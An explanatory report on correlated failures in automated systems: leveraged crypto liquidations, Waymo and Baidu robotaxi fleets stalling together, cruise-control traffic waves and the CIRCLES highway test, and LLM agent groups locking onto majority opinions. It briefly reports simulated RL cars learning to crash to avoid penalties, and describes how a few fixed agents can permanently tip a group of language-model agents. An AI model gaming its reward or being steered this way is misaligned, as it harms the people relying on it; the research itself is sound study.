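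The loop is easier to identify here than in 2010 because it follows from the exchanges' rules. Suppose a trader puts up $100, borrows $900 and buys $1,000 worth of a coin. If the price falls 10 per cent, the coins are worth only the $900 the trader owes. To protect the lender, the exchange's software sells them shortly before the price falls that far. But the sale lowers the price, which can trigger the sale of the next borrower's coins, much as each disconnection in Spain raised the voltage for the remaining plants.

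None of this requires AI, but regulators worry that AI could make more firms act alike. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that AI-based trading strategies could lead firms to hold increasingly similar positions and react in the same way under stress, which would amplify a shock. It also warned that many firms might rely on the same few models and share their weaknesses. *Flash Crash durch KI-Integration* (2026) reports that Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund warned in July 2026 that market participants' use of AI could lead to herding and flash crashes.

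These are warnings about what could happen, and there is some evidence against them. Hansen and Lee, two economists at the Federal Reserve, replaced people with language models in a 2025 trading experiment. The models copied other traders less often than people had and relied more on their own information. The experiment tested whether traders copy one another, but firms that use the same model and read the same news could all sell at the same moment without copying one another.

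## Robotaxi fleets that stopped together in San Francisco and Wuhan

A driverless taxi that stops when its software is uncertain protects its passengers, much as a power plant protects its equipment by disconnecting from the grid. But when many taxis stop at once, they block the streets. This happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 to cars run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, and in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 to cars run by the Chinese technology company Baidu. Power plants and trading firms have many owners, but a single company ran all the stopped cars in each city, so divided ownership can't explain why nobody kept the streets clear.

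### The San Francisco blackout

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. A Waymo car treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where vehicles stop and take turns to cross. Sometimes, though, it first sends a request for a person at the company to confirm that it is safe to go. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) explains that these remote helpers send advice but don't take control. The car waits for the advice, then drives on by itself.

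According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage caused a spike in requests from the cars, which led to a backlog. In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses the taxi service, Waymo (2026) reported that signals began to fail around noon and that the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above their usual level and answers took longer. Some cars waited at dark intersections for a reply, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service and stepped up efforts to park the cars or return them to its depots.

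A committee of the city's Board of Supervisors questioned Waymo about this on 2 March 2026. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials cited nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote in its summary of the hearing that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, but this confuses stoppages with cars. Waymo had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco, and 829 of them drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. There were exactly 1,593 stoppages, an average of just under two for each of those 829 cars.

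In more than 96 per cent of the stoppages, the car drove on by itself. At most 63 ended otherwise, which fits the SFCTA's figure of at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve. The total number of stoppages includes some with other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so it doesn't show how many the backlog caused. Even if every stoppage had happened at a dark signal, the cars would still have crossed dark signals at least 5,400 times without a stoppage.

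The stops that did occur were enough to delay emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency filed for the city's emergency services as well, describes three cases:

- At 2:20 p.m. firefighters reached the burning substation and had to move a Waymo car that was in the way of other fire crews.
- An ambulance dispatched at 5:14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late.
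- A fire crew on its way to another fire found a Waymo car blocking the street. A dispatcher called the company at 5:43 p.m. and was still on hold ten minutes later.

The car at the substation was in the way more than two hours before the surge Waymo described, so the backlog can't explain every obstruction. The city acknowledged that it couldn't fully separate the cars' effect from the outage's. It found 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo car blocked public transport, delaying one bus or tram by 41 minutes.

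Waymo's telephone line for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At the hearing, Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to both the cars and the dispatchers.

### Why the human check failed

Waymo introduced the confirmation requests early in its service, when it had fewer cars, and found that they worked during smaller outages. At the hearing, it would not say how many helpers it has per car, so the numbers in the following example are invented.

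Suppose a helper can answer one request a minute, and a small fleet sends an average of 5 requests a minute, at unrelated moments. With 12 helpers, requests exceed capacity in only about 2 minutes out of every 1,000. A fleet ten times as large sends an average of 50 requests a minute, but it doesn't need 120 helpers. Some cars happen to need help while others don't, so the larger fleet's total varies less relative to its average. With 70 helpers, requests exceed capacity in about 3 minutes out of every 1,000.

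Now a blackout doubles the number of requests from every car. The small fleet sends 10 a minute, which its 12 helpers can handle. The large fleet sends 100, and its 70 helpers fall behind by 30 every minute. After 20 minutes, 600 cars are waiting, and the next car to ask will wait more than eight minutes for an answer. If requests then return to 50 a minute, the helpers can reduce the queue by only 20 cars a minute, so clearing it takes another half hour.

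The larger fleet had fewer helpers per car because the company could normally rely on the cars needing help at different times. In a blackout, many cars need help at once. Hiring 30 more helpers would solve the problem in this example, but they would have nothing to do on most days, and a worse blackout could still overwhelm them.

Unlike a queue of computers that keep retrying, this one levels off once enough cars are standing still, because a waiting car sends no new requests. But by then the cars are blocking streets, and other vehicles, including other Waymo cars, can get stuck behind them.

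A slow recovery would fit the city's records, in which reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. But the cars also had to drive back to their depots through the same dark intersections, so the records can't show how much of the delay came from the queue.

### What counts as a safe stop

When a driverless car can't continue its trip, it should reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a January draft of the state's rules, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The definition doesn't mention leaving room for an ambulance to get past.

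In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that a stop should have to meet a minimum standard before it counts as a car handling its own failure. That standard affects a car's classification. A level 4 car can handle its own failures without a human taking over, while a level 3 car may need a human to take over when asked. In Smith's view, a car that simply pauses in a lane of moving traffic, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in level 3.

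Smith also criticises treating each car as independent. In San Francisco, some Waymo cars were blocking others, so helpers may have needed to free them in a particular order. Suppose three cars are stopped in one lane and the front car was the last to ask for help. A helper who answers requests in the order they arrived will start with the two rear cars, but neither can move. Answering the front car first would have freed all three. Somebody has to look at the cars' positions together to work out the right order, because no single car's request contains that information.

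When Smith first wrote, the cause was still unknown. Experts told Axios they suspected that the cars had lost their phone connections. Smith raised that possibility and two others: the cars might have rejected the helpers' advice, or Waymo might lack a good system for sorting and assigning many requests at once. Waymo's explanation, published three days after the blackout, best fits the last possibility.

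### Waymo's changes and the jam of 4 July

Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the commission needed to address in its review of the rules. It argued that its cars had recognised dark signals correctly in the vast majority of cases and that it was already fixing the rest.

Waymo made two main changes. A sudden increase in requests about dark signals now sets off an internal alert, so that staff can act sooner. The company can also mark a region as having a blackout and notify the cars there. At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that notified cars no longer need to contact a helper at dark signals.

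These are sensible remedies, because the first measures the load from the whole fleet and the second reduces it. But the second works only if the message gets through, and it doesn't help when a fleet gets stuck for reasons other than dark signals.

On 4 July 2026, after a fireworks show at the Golden Gate Bridge, dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in heavy traffic in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge. ABC7 News' *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that some of the cars ran out of power and that many people in the area lost phone service. Waymo said extreme congestion had disrupted "several" of its vehicles. CBS News' *San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations* reports that tow trucks got stuck in the same traffic and that some of the cars took three to four hours to remove.

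Nobody has published a full account of why the cars stopped. More than 100,000 people had come to the waterfront and the bridge was closed, so human drivers would have been stuck too. Philip Koopman, a driverless-car expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told ABC7 News that a car without a phone connection can't get help, and that even with a connection, a few dozen helpers can't free 100 cars at once.

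### The Wuhan stoppage

Wuhan police began receiving calls about Baidu taxis stuck in the middle of the road at 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, according to a police notice quoted in HK01's *蘿蔔快跑癱瘓？*. The police gave a "system fault" as the preliminary cause and said that the passengers had got out safely and nobody was hurt.

A traffic officer put the number of stopped cars at 100 or more in a video published by a Shanghai news outlet, according to The Standard's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*. The share of Baidu's Wuhan fleet that stopped is unclear because sources disagree about the fleet's size. Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch* puts it at more than 1,000 cars, while 星岛头条's *萝卜快跑故障后 传官方停发自动驾驶新牌照* (2026) puts it at about 400.

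The press has reported two different causes for the Wuhan stoppage. According to 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), the cars lost contact with Baidu's central computers, which triggered a safety response that stopped them where they were. That fits what Baidu's customer service told passengers, that there was a network problem. But NOWnews' *中國百輛「蘿蔔快跑」癱瘓釀事故初步原因曝！傳北京停發牌照*, citing Nikkei Asia and Reuters, reports a preliminary finding that Baidu engineers had ordered moving cars to stop so they could collect data.

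If the first explanation is right, Wuhan is a clear case of correlated response, in which each car followed its own safety rule and they all did so at once because they shared a connection. If the second is right, people at Baidu chose the stops, though presumably not the traffic jams, and the cars' safety rules played little part. Investigators were due to finish their report by the end of May. In September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not disclosed the cause or what it had fixed.

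Stopping in place was risky on these roads. HK01 describes a passenger whose car halted on an elevated road with trucks speeding past on both sides. The emergency button didn't connect, and after nearly two hours the car moved to the edge of the road by itself. The passenger was still afraid to get out and left only when police and a Baidu driver arrived. 凤凰网 also reports several rear-end collisions with stopped cars.

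### The crash record

Waymo defends its cars by citing more than 100 million miles without a human driver and a record of improving road safety. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at the company published a study of 56.7 million of those miles in 2025, estimating that the cars had 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads.

Waymo has an interest in the result, but a difference that large is hard to dismiss. The San Francisco filings describe delays and the Wuhan police reported no injuries, so the crashes the cars avoid probably matter more so far than the jams they have caused.

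However, a crash rate is a poor guide to what a fleet will do in an emergency. It averages crashes over miles driven, mostly on ordinary days when one car's problem has little to do with another's. It also doesn't count delays, such as an ambulance arriving 40 minutes late. If an earthquake cut power and phone service across the city, hundreds of cars could stop while fire engines and ambulances were needed everywhere. Millions of miles in normal traffic can't show how likely that is or how much harm it would do.

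Making each car safer can also conflict with keeping the streets clear. A car that stops at deep water protects its passengers but can block everyone behind it. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 cars and updated their software after one drove into a flooded road in Texas. During heavy rain in San Francisco that November, Waymo cars stopped in flooded streets and blocked intersections, and the company paused its service, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco* (2026). Nobody has shown that the update caused these stops.

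### Rules for whole fleets

In April, The Straits Times' *China suspends new autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, citing unnamed sources, reported that regulators had responded to the Wuhan outage by halting new permits across the industry, which kept companies from adding cars or expanding to other cities. The authorities were issuing permits again by July, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). On 3 August, 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that Baidu's taxis were back in three districts of Wuhan.

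A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a car to handle the situation with its own systems when communications are unstable or remote help fails. The rule applies to individual cars, but it would reduce the fleet's dependence on a shared connection. It should help if the Wuhan cars stopped because they lost contact with Baidu, but it would help much less if engineers sent them an order to stop.

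The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for autonomous vehicles on 28 April 2026. According to its *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. If officials close an area in an emergency, the company has two minutes to direct its cars to leave. Companies must also report cars that become immobilised, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it.

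The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert, three days before the jam in the Presidio. A car stuck in traffic can't leave when ordered to, so such orders have to come before the streets fill up.

The DMV has since restricted a whole fleet, barring Waymo from the state's freeways in November after some of its cars drove through construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The problem was how individual cars drove, but all of Waymo's cars use the same driving system, so a fault found in a few may affect the rest.

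San Francisco wants the state to go further and require emergency plans scaled to the size of a company's fleet and joint exercises to test them. After the blackout, Koopman and Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road safety regulator, told Reuters that companies should have to meet extra permit requirements once their fleets exceed a certain size. In July 2026 Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state to make companies share live data with the city and prove in tests that their cars can cope with large public events.

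The CPUC has not yet adopted such requirements. In August 2026 it approved Waymo's updated passenger safety plan for a larger service area, according to CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026). Its next major decision, proposed in CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), covers permits, exemptions from older taxi rules, disclosure of where the cars can operate, airport trips and vehicles built without driver controls. The commissioners adopted it unanimously on 3 December, according to Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026). The decision did not settle San Francisco's request for emergency plans.

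## Automated cruise control and traffic waves

A traffic jam can form when nothing is in the way. In 2008 the physicist Yuki Sugiyama and colleagues put 22 cars on a circular single-lane track in Japan, 230 metres around. At first the drivers kept to a steady 30 km/h and traffic flowed smoothly. Then, with no junction, obstacle or collision to cause it, a wave of slow traffic formed and moved backwards around the track, as the maths magazine Plus reported in *Physical demonstration of mathematical traffic model*. Some cars almost stopped, while others sped up to 40 km/h to catch the car in front.

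A stop-and-go jam grows from a small change in speed. One driver eases off, the driver behind notices a moment late and brakes a little harder, and each driver after that does the same until somebody nearly stops. The jam moves backwards along the road because cars join it at the back and leave it at the front. On motorways, these waves move at 10 to 20 km/h, and some travel as far as 50 km, according to *A Review of Stop-and-Go Traffic Wave Suppression Strategies* (2025).

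Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues (2013), in *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit*, varied the number of cars on a 314-metre ring inside a baseball stadium. Traffic flowed freely with up to 25 cars, and jams formed with 28 or more. These results come mostly from the second day. On the first day, speeds varied no more on a crowded ring than on an emptier one, even with 40 cars, and the researchers thought the drivers had been extremely cautious. They left most of that day's data out of their analysis, but the difference between the two days suggests that jams depend on how people drive as well as on how many cars there are.

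The ring experiments show that a jam can form without a bottleneck, such as a busy slip road. They don't establish how many motorway jams form this way, and some traffic engineers argue that every real jam starts at a bottleneck.

### String stability

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a chosen speed and slows it automatically when it gets too close to the car ahead. A line of cars is string stable if no follower amplifies the speed changes of the car in front. One can test this by making the leader's speed rise and fall at a fixed frequency and measuring the gain, which is the size of the follower's speed swings divided by the size of the leader's. The gain can vary with frequency, and string stability requires it to be at most 1 at every frequency.

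Gains multiply along a line of cars, so two designs that a passenger in any one car would hardly tell apart can have opposite effects on a disturbance. After 30 cars, the disturbance grows to about 4.3 times its original size if every car has a gain of 1.05 (1.05³⁰), but shrinks to about 55% of that size if every car has a gain of 0.98 (0.98³⁰).

String stability is therefore a compositional guarantee. Engineers can measure the gain of one car behind one leader, and if every model passes, the swings can't grow along the line, however long it is and whichever models it contains. The charger limit of 0.8 kW, by contrast, protected the street's cable only until an eleventh household joined. String stability doesn't prevent collisions or the jam that forms where two lanes merge into one.

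A following car may amplify a disturbance if its software keeps a constant distance from the car ahead. Suppose two cars are 30 metres apart, and the leader slows from 30 metres a second to 27. If the follower does the same one second later, the gap shrinks to 27 metres. Software that keeps a constant gap of 30 metres must then drive the car slower than 27 metres a second for a while to restore the gap, so the next car behind faces a larger change in speed. Software that keeps a constant time gap of one second sets the gap to the distance the car covers in that time. At the new speed that is 27 metres, which is already the gap, so the follower doesn't need to slow down any further.

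Gunter, Gloudemans and colleagues (2019), in *Are commercially implemented adaptive cruise control systems string stable?*, describe cruise control with a simple model:

acceleration = k₁ × (gap − standstill gap − T × own speed) + k₂ × (leader's speed − own speed)

T is the time gap, k₁ is how strongly the car corrects its distance, and k₂ is how strongly it matches the leader's speed. Their full model also includes a delay in the sensors. Without the delay, the square of the gain at frequency ω is

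(k₁² + k₂²ω²) / ((k₁ − ω²)² + (k₁T + k₂)²ω²)

This is at most 1 when ω² + k₁(k₁T² + 2k₂T − 2) ≥ 0. The condition is hardest to meet for slow swings, where ω is near zero, so the line is string stable exactly when k₁T² + 2k₂T ≥ 2. A car that keeps a constant distance has T = 0, which makes the left side zero, so it amplifies slow swings whatever its other settings.

### Tests of commercial systems

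Gunter and colleagues tested seven 2018 car models from two manufacturers over more than 1,200 miles. In each test, one car followed a leader that changed speed in a planned pattern. They fitted a car-following model to the recordings and found that all seven cars were string unstable at both the shortest and longest gap settings, meaning that changes in speed would grow as they passed back through a line of such cars.

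In the simplified condition above, the fitted values give totals between about 0.3 and 0.9, well below the 2 that stability requires. The longest setting did not produce stability either, partly because all seven cars responded more weakly to differences in speed at that setting.

The researchers also lined up seven identical cars behind a leader, all at the shortest setting. When the leader slowed from 50 mph to 44, each car braked harder than the one before it. The last car dropped below 25 mph, where its cruise control switched off and the driver had to take over. The slowdown had grown from 6 mph to 25 mph, so each car multiplied it by about 1.23 on average. The fitted model had predicted a milder slowdown, so it may understate the instability.

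Gunter and colleagues did not compare the systems with human drivers, who also amplify disturbances, so automated cruise control could still be an improvement. They tested systems from only two manufacturers, and newer systems may behave differently. An unstable system also doesn't amplify every disturbance. *Model based string stability of adaptive cruise control systems using field data* (Gunter, Janssen and colleagues, 2019), a separate study of a 2015 luxury electric car, found that the car's cruise control was string unstable but that lines of cars of moderate length could still damp some disturbances. One would expect this if the system's gain is above 1 at some frequencies and below 1 at others.

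### Longer gaps and road capacity

The simplest way to make a line of cars stable is to leave longer gaps, but then fewer cars fit on the road. Suppose cars travel at 25 metres a second (90 km/h) and each needs 10 metres for its length and standstill gap. One car then passes every T + 0.4 seconds. The table shows how many cars a lane can carry and how quickly each must respond to be string stable, if k₁ is 0.05 and the sensors have no delay. The response time is 1/k₂, roughly the time a car takes to remove two thirds of a difference in speed.

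| Time gap (seconds) | Cars per lane per hour | Slowest stable response (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3,000 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | 2,250 | 1.2 |
| 2.0 | 1,500 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 1,240 | 3.0 |

The car used in the eight-car test had a time gap of about 0.8 seconds at its shortest setting and a response time of about 3 seconds. With that response time, it would need a gap of 2.5 seconds to be stable, which would cut the lane's capacity from 3,000 cars an hour to 1,240. To be stable at its actual gap, it would have to respond in 0.8 seconds, but the fitted sensor delay alone was 0.95 seconds. A quicker response also makes passengers feel more of the small speed changes of the car ahead.

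The loss of capacity is smaller in practice than in theory, because a lane of unstable cars won't carry 3,000 an hour for long. Traffic at that density breaks up into waves, which also reduce the flow. Another option is to connect the cars, so that each one receives a signal about a slowdown further ahead before it reaches the car in front. Experiments cited by Gunter and colleagues show that connected cars can be string stable, and they can also drive with very small gaps. However, these benefits depend on the connection working.

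Drivers have little reason to choose the longer gap, because it encourages other drivers to cut in and the smoother traffic benefits the people behind. As with route choice, each driver bears only part of the delay their decision causes.

### One controlled car on a ring

Smoothing traffic doesn't require every car to be stable. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) ran three experiments with 21 or 22 cars on a 260-metre ring. In each one, a wave formed while everyone drove normally. Then a single car's speed control was changed so that it drove at roughly the average speed of the traffic, letting the gap ahead grow when the car in front sped up and shrink when that car slowed down.

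| What controlled the car's speed | Variation in speed | Fuel use | Cars per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program with a target speed set by an observer | −80.8% | −42.5% | +14.1% |
| Trained driver with a target speed set by an observer | −49.5% | −22.1% | +9.8% |
| Program that estimated its own target | −54.7% | −28.1% | −2.5% |

The trained driver's success shows that the benefit comes from the style of driving and doesn't depend on automation. In the first experiment, traffic was smoothest when the car's target speed was 7.5 metres a second. At a target of 8 metres a second, which was faster than the traffic, a wave formed again. The wave also returned when the program was switched off.

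These percentages compare the best period under control with the period when the wave first appeared, so they show what the method can achieve rather than its average effect. The track had one lane, so nobody could cut into the gap in front of the controlled car. The researchers had also told the other drivers to close any gaps so they wouldn't smooth out the waves themselves.

One car can have such a large effect because a wave on a ring keeps coming back to it. Suppose 21 ordinary cars each make the wave 5% larger and the controlled car cuts it to 30% of its size. In one lap, the ordinary cars multiply the wave's size by 1.05²¹, or about 2.8, and the controlled car then brings it down to about 84% of its original size. The wave therefore dies out over several laps.

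This is an example of the small-gain theorem, which the engineer George Zames published in 1966. It applies to stable parts connected in a feedback loop, where each part's output affects the next and the last part's output affects the first. If the gains around the loop multiply to less than 1, a limited disturbance produces only a limited response. The selling program in the 2010 flash crash was part of a similar loop, in which sales could level off only if each contract sold led, on average, to less than one further sale.

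The theorem is conservative, because a loop with a gain above 1 may still be stable if the disturbance returns at a moment when it counteracts itself. But one can apply the theorem without knowing exactly how the parts work, as long as one knows the gain of each.

On an open road, a wave passes each controlled car only once. With the same numbers, the controlled car would shrink the wave to 0.3 of its size. The wave would then grow by 5 per cent at every car behind, returning to its original size after about 25 cars. A long motorway would therefore need roughly one controlled car in every 25 to keep traffic smooth.

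### The highway test near Nashville

In November 2022 a research project called CIRCLES put 100 specially equipped cars into rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *CIRCLES*, the project's final report, gives their share of local traffic as roughly 2 per cent. Each car had its own controller, but a central Speed Planner also sent target speeds over the mobile network, as *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles (CAVs)* (2025) describes. The test therefore combined control of individual cars with control based on the state of the whole road.

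Most of the cars used a controller that the researchers had trained in simulation with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a high score. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score at first counted only the controlled car's own fuel use and comfort, and that the simulated cars learned to crash to avoid penalties. A later version saved fuel for the controlled car but not for the traffic as a whole. The team then scored the fuel use of the controlled car and the 24 cars behind it, and also had the program plan further ahead. Average fuel economy in the simulation rose by 20 per cent, and the controlled car saved fuel as well.

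On the road, the researchers used data from 276 roadside cameras to compare traffic close behind a controlled car with traffic further back. They couldn't measure the controlled cars' total effect, because nobody knows what traffic would have been like on the same mornings without them. Comparing different days didn't work either, because Tuesday, the day with no controlled cars, had bad weather, and problems with the central server affected the tests on Wednesday and Thursday.

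Speeds varied less and cars burned less fuel close behind the controlled cars. On Friday, the only day when all 100 cars ran the controller without reported faults, a combined measure of how widely speeds and accelerations varied in slow traffic was 29 per cent lower within 300 metres behind a controlled car than between 300 and 600 metres behind. Jang and colleagues call these findings preliminary. Cars close behind were also slower on average, which could partly explain why they burned fuel more slowly.

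In *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023) followed one of the 100 cars, a Toyota with a different controller, through a single wave in one lane. The variance of speed was 52 per cent lower in the 400 metres behind the car than in the 1,400 metres ahead of it. Swings in speed began to reappear about 600 metres behind the car, and over the full 1,400 metres behind it there was no benefit. This is consistent with ordinary drivers rebuilding a wave after a controlled car has damped it, but the evidence comes from only one wave.

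The project aimed to show that smoothing traffic could cut energy use by at least 10 per cent, according to CPS-VO's *Congestion Impacts Reduction via CAV-in-the-loop Lagrangian Energy Smoothing (CIRCLES)*. The results are good evidence that a controlled car can smooth the traffic just behind it, but they don't establish an energy saving for the whole road.

### Contracts and what they assume

Engineers can use assume-guarantee contracts to specify how the parts of a system depend on each other. Each contract pairs an assumption about a part's surroundings with a guarantee about the part's own behavior. For a line of cars, each contract might guarantee that a car's speed will vary by no more than 3 km/h if the speed of the car ahead varies by no more than 3 km/h. Each car's guarantee then satisfies the assumption in the contract of the car behind it. If one car turns a variation of 3 km/h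 into 3.2, the contract of the car behind it no longer applies.

This reasoning is circular on a ring, because the first car's assumption depends on the last car's guarantee. The small-gain theorem resolves the circularity if the disturbance shrinks on every lap.

The Toyota's safety rule works in the same way. It calculates the highest speed from which the car could stop safely even if the leader braked as hard as possible. Suppose both cars can slow by 6 metres a second every second, the leader is travelling at 20 metres a second, the gap is 27 metres, and the cars must stop at least 2 metres apart. The leader needs 33 metres to stop, so the Toyota has 58 metres, and it can stop within that distance from about 26 metres a second if it brakes at once. The proof assumes that the car starts at a safe speed, that nobody makes an unsafe lane change, and that the sensor detects the car ahead.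 During the experiment, the sensor's signal dropped out several times. The software could then have greatly overestimated the gap, so Hayat and colleagues added a rule for lost signals.

Guarantees of this kind require knowing how the machines interact. In a single lane, a car affects the one behind it mainly through its speed and the distance between them, so a test with two cars captures most of the interaction. But when another driver cuts in, the gap halves at once, and measurements of how a car follows a steady leader don't cover that case.

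They also need a measurable gain. Measuring a car's gain takes a test track and accurate position data, and the result holds only for the speeds and disturbances tested. The cars in the eight-car test behaved differently below 25 mph, when their cruise control switched off. A software update can also change a car's gain. AI agents affect each other through messages, which have no obvious gain.

The control structure also has to stay fixed, because multiplying the gains relies on each car responding only to the one ahead. If all the cars also follow a central planner, one bad instruction can slow them all at once, even if each is string stable. Engineers would then have to include the planner and its connections to the cars in the proof.

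Finally, the guarantee for a whole line requires every car to meet the condition, but engineers can't test and certify human drivers. A mixture can still be stable. If every fifth car is controlled and has a gain of 0.8, and the four human-driven cars between have gains of 1.05, each group of five shrinks a disturbance to about 0.97 of its size. If only one car in ten is controlled, each group of ten makes the disturbance about 24 per cent larger. Stability therefore depends on the mix of cars on the road at the time, so testing a single car can't show whether the traffic will be stable.

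## Language models that follow the majority

When AI agents' messages to each other are just lists of who supports which option, researchers can measure how strongly a list sways the agent that reads it. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, did this with groups of 50 copies of one language model. They found that a group could settle on and keep an opinion that its members would otherwise tend to reject.

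Each of the 50 agents starts with one of two opposing opinions. At each step, the researchers pick one agent at random, show it which opinion each of the other 49 supports, and ask which it supports. The agent gets no arguments and no instruction to agree with anyone. It has no memory of earlier steps and isn't shown its own last answer. The researchers used nine models and 100 pairs of opinions, most of them political, plus a few like pizza and pasta.

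One of the models was Gemma 3 27B, which Google publishes for anyone to run. When its 50 agents started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification", they always settled on self-identification. When 35 to 40 of them started with biological sex classification, some runs settled on that position and others on self-identification. When 45 did, nearly every run settled on biological sex classification. When the choice was between renewable energy and fossil fuels, the same model's agents always settled on renewable energy, even when very few supported it at first.

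### The pull of the majority and the model's own bias

Let m be the balance of opinion, which is the number of agents that support option A minus the number that support B, divided by the size of the group. It is 1 if everyone supports A, −1 if everyone supports B and 0 if the group is evenly split. De Marzo and colleagues found that, for almost all models and opinions, this formula gives the probability that an agent picks A:

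P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0 at 0, so P rises from 0 to 1. β measures how strongly the majority influences the agent. At β = 0, the agent picks at random, and at high β it nearly always joins the larger side. h is the model's own bias towards A. It is on the same scale as m, so a bias of 0.2 has the same effect as five of the 50 agents switching from B to A.

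In a model with β = 3 and h = 0.2, an agent picks A 77 per cent of the time when the others are evenly split, but only 3 per cent of the time when 45 of the 50 support B.

β is also a gain, like the one that engineers measure for a car with cruise control. In an evenly split group with no bias, one agent's switch leads on average to β further switches once everyone has answered again. If β is above 1, a small majority therefore tends to grow.

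Physicists have long used the same formula for magnets, in which each atom tends to line up with the others. For a magnet, h is an outside magnetic field, and β is higher when the magnet is colder. The match lets researchers apply well-understood mathematics to the group, though it doesn't mean that language models work like atoms.

### When a group stays stuck

Count an answer of A as 1 and an answer of B as −1. An agent's average answer is then 2P − 1, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops drifting when this average equals the balance it already has:

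m = tanh[β(m + h)]

With β = 3 and h = 0.2, this equation has three solutions. Two are stable, one at m = 0.998, where almost everyone supports A, and one at m = −0.98, where almost everyone supports B. The third, m = −0.31, is a tipping point at which about 35 per cent of the group supports A. The group drifts to A if support for A is above that level and to B if it is below. A group in which only 15 of the 50 agents start with A will therefore usually end up with B, although each agent would pick A 77 per cent of the time if the others were evenly split. Chance can push a small group back over the tipping point, but this becomes much rarer as groups grow.

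Plotting both sides of the equation against m shows when a group can get stuck. The left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-shaped curve whose steepest slope is β. If β is 1 or less, the curve crosses the line only once, on the side the model is biased towards, so the group can't stay stuck. If β is above 1 and the bias is small, they cross three times. Increasing the bias towards A shifts the curve to the left until the two crossings on the B side merge and the curve just touches the line there. Any further increase removes the stuck state.

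At the touching point the curve's slope is also 1. Where the two sides are equal, that slope is β(1 − m²), so m = −√(1 − 1/β). Putting this back into the equation gives the largest bias against which a group can stay stuck:

h = √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) × artanh √(1 − 1/β)

Artanh is the inverse of tanh. The limit is about 0.14 at β = 1.5 (0.577 − 0.658/1.5) and about 0.43 at β = 3 (0.816 − 1.146/3).

If the majority's pull is strong enough, a group can get stuck on B even when its models clearly prefer A. In an evenly split group, a model with a bias right at the limit would pick A 60 per cent of the time at β = 1.5 and 93 per cent of the time at β = 3.

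For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs fell in the region where a group can get stuck. The share was about 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini, cheaper versions of Gemini and ChatGPT. To check the theory, the researchers took 20 random pairs for each of the nine models and started groups with 95 per cent of agents holding the opinion the model disfavoured. The formula separated the pairs for which groups stayed stuck from those for which they recovered.

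### Tipping a group for good

De Marzo and colleagues also added agents that never change their opinion, then removed them. On the gender question, 35 fixed agents beside the 50 ordinary ones moved the group to the opinion it disfavoured, and it stayed there after they were removed. On renewable energy, the group returned to its old opinion once the fixed agents were removed, even when there had been 225 of them.

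The tipped group is in a metastable state, like the server overloaded by retries. The fixed agents have left, but each remaining agent still sees a majority for B. The agents store no history, so the current list of opinions is the only record of what happened.

For the model with β = 3 and h = 0.2, the theory predicts that about 28 fixed agents can tip a group of 50 away from A. Only about 8 agents fixed on A can bring it back, because the model is biased towards A. For some opinion pairs in the study, fixed agents numbering less than 10 per cent of the group were enough to tip it.

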